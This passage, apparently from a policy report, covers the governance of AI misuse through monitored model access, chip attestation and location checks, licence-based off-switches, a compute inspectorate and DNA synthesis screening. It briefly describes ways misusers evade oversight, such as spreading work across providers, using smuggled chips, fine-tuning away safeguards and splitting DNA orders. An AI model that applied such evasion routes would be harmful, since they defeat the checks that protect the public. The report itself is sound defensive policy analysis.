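| Restriction alone | Shadow AI, foreign providers and smuggled chips | Use by people who kept their access, and little else |
| Restriction with a governed alternative | Mostly monitored services, except for people who want to avoid oversight | Most legitimate use |
| Open weights with checks in hardware | Any place with suitable chips | Whatever the chips record and report |

A supervised alternative mainly changes what honest users do, but this can also make misusers easier to find. Suppose 100,000 people lose access to a model and 100 of them intend harm (all figures here are invented). Without an alternative, 40% of the honest users and 90 of the misusers move to unsupervised models, so about one in 445 users of those models intends harm. With a good alternative, only 2% of the honest users and 80 of the misusers move, so about one in 26 does. An investigator who can see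 who rents chips then has far fewer innocent people to rule out.

Gomes prefers open weights with checks in hardware, but most of the technology for this doesn't exist yet. Monitored access could start much sooner.

### Monitored access for vetted users

Cloud companies already collect much of what a supervisor would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of supervising AI through its hardware by how ready they are, and billing and service records are among the most ready. These records show which chips a customer uses, how many, for how long and with how much power, without the cloud company having to read the customer's data. Software has used such signals to tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who disguise what they are doing.

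These records can reveal a large training run but not an attack. A customer who rents 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3 gets the same bill whether they are breaking into a hospital's network or testing their own. The company that hosts a model can see the requests, so a governed alternative for dangerous capabilities needs supervision of both the model and the chips.

The provider would do most of the vetting, as under a licensing system, but governments can also approve organisations in advance. Gomes cites the US Validated End User programme, which began in 2007 and lets approved organisations abroad receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they accept monitoring and promise to use the goods as agreed. A similar programme for AI models could spare an approved foreign hospital from applying again for each new model.

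If one company refuses a customer, the customer can try another, or split its work among several so that none sees all of it. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for seeking out whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. He wants the United States and China to agree on common safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, and to share information about people who attempt such misuse.

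Honest users will stay only if supervised access is about as cheap and convenient as the alternative. The OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. If so, a government would have to pay $6 to $9 of every $10 spent on an American model to match their price. It could afford that for volunteer maintainers and hospital security teams, but hardly for every business. Supervising the companies that already host open-weight models would probably cost less. Customers could then use Kimi K3 at its usual price through a host that looks for misuse, without buying accelerators.

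For poorer countries, Gomes proposes that development banks pay for pilot projects in health, farming and education. Regional organisations such as the African Union would check compliance, so that richer countries don't control the supervision as well as the technology. Sastry and colleagues discuss spreading AI computing more widely across countries, and note that some governments already subsidise it for users outside the big technology companies.

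Supervision also reduces customers' privacy, because the provider can see their data. Confidential computing can avoid this by letting a customer use a model without revealing the questions or answers to the company that runs the machines, but that company then can't check them for misuse. A provider could run its safeguards inside the protected system, where they would still block individual requests. But the provider would have much more trouble noticing a campaign like GTG-1002's, which Anthropic traced by looking at activity across many targets.

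### What a chip can prove, and to whom

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps a computation separate from the rest of the machine. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what the chip is running. The process works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and keeps a record that lets others recognise its signature.
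2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the basic software that controls it, comes from the manufacturer.
3. Someone who wants proof sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs a reply containing that number and a fingerprint of its firmware and settings. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved version.
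5. The person relying on the result decides what to do. A developer might send the chip the key that decrypts a model's weights.

This proves that a genuine chip is running known software, but not that the user means well. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that to govern AI agents, officials need to know what an agent can do as well as whether it runs on verified hardware.

The protection slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. However, chip designers achieved this partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks, which is reasonable when a cloud company guards the building but not when the person under supervision owns the chip.

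Until recently, confidential computing also didn't suit large models. Gomes notes that most of it runs on ordinary processors, and cites tests in which GPUs ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast on average. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it didn't yet support work spread over several GPUs. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system partly removes this limit. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts the connections between all 72 GPUs in a rack, and Nvidia also says it protects the full rack. One rack has more than the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, but a training cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill nearly 1,400 racks.

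*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more extensive system, FlexHEG, which would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record them and sign statements about them. Thousands of chips could combine their records into a single statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone broke into the enclosure, the system would erase the signing key, so the guarantee processor could no longer sign statements.

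| What a chip would show | Who would learn it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That it is genuine and runs approved firmware | A customer, or a developer about to send it a model | Available on recent Nvidia GPUs |
| Roughly where it is | Nvidia and Commerce Department auditors | Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but no US law requires it |
| How much computation went into a model | A regulator or treaty body | Proposed |
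| That its owner has a current licence | The licensing authority | Proposed |

Location is the easiest of these to add to existing chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after t seconds means that the chip is at most

d = ct / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres, and replies to several servers narrow the area down. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

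The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS lacks the resources to follow smuggled chips through long chains of dealers. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements potentially unworkable, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

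On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared the bill that week for inclusion in the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed the act.

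### Years of partial coverage

Officials would have to wait much longer for chips that can report how people train models. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. If work began in January 2027, that would happen between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to take part.

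Gomes answers that new rules don't have to cover everything at once. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, also allowed a transition of several years. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the checks, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years.

This works well for frontier training, which needs huge numbers of recent chips, but poorly for misuse, because an attacker needs only a few dozen chips and older ones would still work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) offers a partial remedy for older hardware: tests that infer how busy a GPU is from how it handles set tasks. But these tests require access to the GPU, which a criminal wouldn't provide.

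Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG would govern only the most computation-intensive AI. They also concede that a chip can't detect whether someone looking for software flaws plans to fix or exploit them.

These limits are a serious problem for Gomes's preferred regime. Anyone who can download a model's weights can run them on a chip that reports nothing. Preventing this with hardware requires weights that stay encrypted and run only on approved chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest this for dangerous models, and one of Gomes's starting rules would tie frontier models to approved installations to stop people from copying them freely. Such a model isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because someone other than the user decides where it can run. It would still suit many users better than a hosted model. A hospital, for example, could run it on site and keep its data there.

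Another of Gomes's starting rules would require chips to keep a signed record of training runs above a certain size. Like the reporting laws, it would miss the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards.

### Who could switch the chips off

Some designs would let a chip work only while its owner has a valid licence. In one that Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits would each control an essential part of the chip and stop it when the licence ran out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. A RAND proposal would instead slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

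A country might buy its own chips to avoid depending on a foreign government, but a licence of this kind recreates that dependency. The foreign government could stop the country's data centres from running any model, whereas before it could only withdraw a model it hosted. Gomes cites Lennart Heim's warning that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. The Chip Security Act doesn't include one, but Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to check their licences before connecting.

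Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing the power to stop the chips among several governments. Whether this works depends on what happens when the governments disagree. If five governments must all approve each renewal, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing, but no single government can do this if the chips keep running unless four of the five vote to stop them. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

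Even a system meant only for verification could contain an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, to keep their security up to date, chips might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. Whoever signs the updates could then shut the chips down by withholding an update. A safer default would let an outdated chip keep running but stop it from producing valid attestations.

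Governments might also use the checks for purposes unrelated to safety. Gomes cites Vipra's argument that such function creep is likely, because a state that can monitor computing can also shut down activity it finds inconvenient or favour certain companies. He would require several parties to approve any enforcement, keep tamper-evident public records, set expiry dates for the rules and give civil society groups a formal role in oversight. Requiring several parties' approval is probably the strongest protection, because a government that wanted to abuse the system could renew the rules and ignore the critics. Exempting small-scale computing, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, would also protect most individuals.

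### An inspectorate for computing power

Gomes wants an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and began inspecting nuclear facilities soon after. States declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals, cameras and visits.

No such body exists for AI. The one Gomes proposes would record how much computation each large model took to train, its size and type, whether it had passed safety tests, and what limits applied to its use. Missing reports, unexplained computing or a credible tip would lead to closer inspection. A developer that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem. It could then lose its certification and, in serious cases, face export controls from member states.

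Accounting works well for nuclear material because a bomb needs a minimum amount of it, which the IAEA puts at roughly eight kilograms for plutonium. If someone removes that much from a store, the accounts no longer balance. Someone can copy the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 without removing anything, so an AI inspectorate would have to count chips and computation instead of models.

Some important AI research needs very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developing about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The paper is about enforcing a halt on some AI research, which is harder than checking declared data centres, but inspectors looking for criminals with an open-weight model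 would have much the same difficulty.

Inspecting large data centres is more realistic. Ansari considers it possible with current technology, although it takes a lot of staff. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site in a member state at short notice, but no state has ever used that right. Ansari argues that hardware only needs to show when somebody has tampered with it, not make tampering impossible, because a broken seal is a good reason for inspectors to visit.

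The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. An AI agreement would probably need to offer chips or supervised models in a similar way, since a country that gained nothing would have little reason to let inspectors in.

### Controlling what turns a capability into harm

These measures all supervise models or the chips they run on. Sytsma would also protect the physical inputs to an attack, which for a biological weapon may include synthetic DNA. In the break-even test, screening DNA orders lowers c for every substitute, because even the best unsupervised model is less useful to someone who can't get the material.

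In the opinion piece *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, writes that the company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Many DNA suppliers follow a common screening protocol, but doing so is voluntary. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from one that doesn't. Screening can therefore displace orders to other suppliers, just as restricting one AI model can displace users to another. Gammack also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles the original, or divide it into harmless-looking parts that a customer orders separately.

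US law still leaves most DNA synthesis screening to the companies. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the executive branch has designed a screening system for federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend it to other buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would do so by directing the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A California bill proposes similar rules for that state.

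Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual support for legislation from both parties and from the industry, but lists gridlock in Congress as one obstacle. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins suggests that US rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

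Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that their organisation, Sentinel Bio, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also hopes legitimate customers will still get DNA cheaply and easily.

Suppose 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of those would recognise a particular dangerous order. A company chosen at random would then stop it 72% of the time. Someone who could try five companies without consequences would have about an 81% chance of getting the order filled by at least one, if the companies' results were independent. Companies therefore need to warn each other or the police as well as refuse the order. Monrad and colleagues want to make each attempt riskier by keeping attackers from finding out which companies might let an order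 through.

Few kinds of misuse depend on a physical input that is so easy to control. Breaking into a computer network requires no laboratory supplies, so the nearest equivalent to controlling them is fixing the network's flaws before an attack.

### How restrictions and alternatives affect each other

A restriction can give a government time to set up a supervised alternative, provided the alternative is ready before open-weight models catch up. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Anthropic went from about 50 Glasswing partners to plans for roughly 200 in two months, so a provider can vet important organisations in that time. FlexHEG chips would arrive years too late, so a government that restricts a model while it waits for them would need some other source of supervised access.

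Chip export controls can last longer, and they give buyers a reason to accept verification. Gomes suggests lighter controls for chips with certified safeguards. A data centre in a country that can't easily buy advanced chips might agree to prove where its chips are in exchange for a reliable supply. Supervised access also reduces smuggling demand, because a company that can rent chips legally has less need to buy smuggled ones.

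The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres may make Chinese developers harder to supervise. Large Chinese customers were renting chips from companies that kept records of their use and could have reported unusual activity. If those customers move to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, US officials will find it harder to see what they are doing. Slowing Chinese developers may still justify the rule.

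Sudden cut-offs do even more damage to a supervised service, because they hurt the people who agreed to use it. In June 2026, a company that had given Anthropic its details and accepted monitoring lost access to Fable 5, while one running GLM-5.2 on its own computers was unaffected. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, a week after a presidential memorandum listed help with vetting staff as one way the government could work with AI companies.

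Even a small risk of another cut-off can change what a sensible company does. Suppose a supervised model saves a business $100,000 a year compared with running its own, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $1 million (both figures are invented). The business should stay only while it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 10% a year. If its estimate rose from 2% before June to 15% afterwards, it should leave, even though it never wanted to avoid supervision.

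A government could prevent much of this by promising vetted organisations that they would keep access during an investigation unless it had evidence against them. The exemptions Commerce granted on 26 June had a similar effect for the organisations on its list, but they came two weeks late and won't protect anyone next time.
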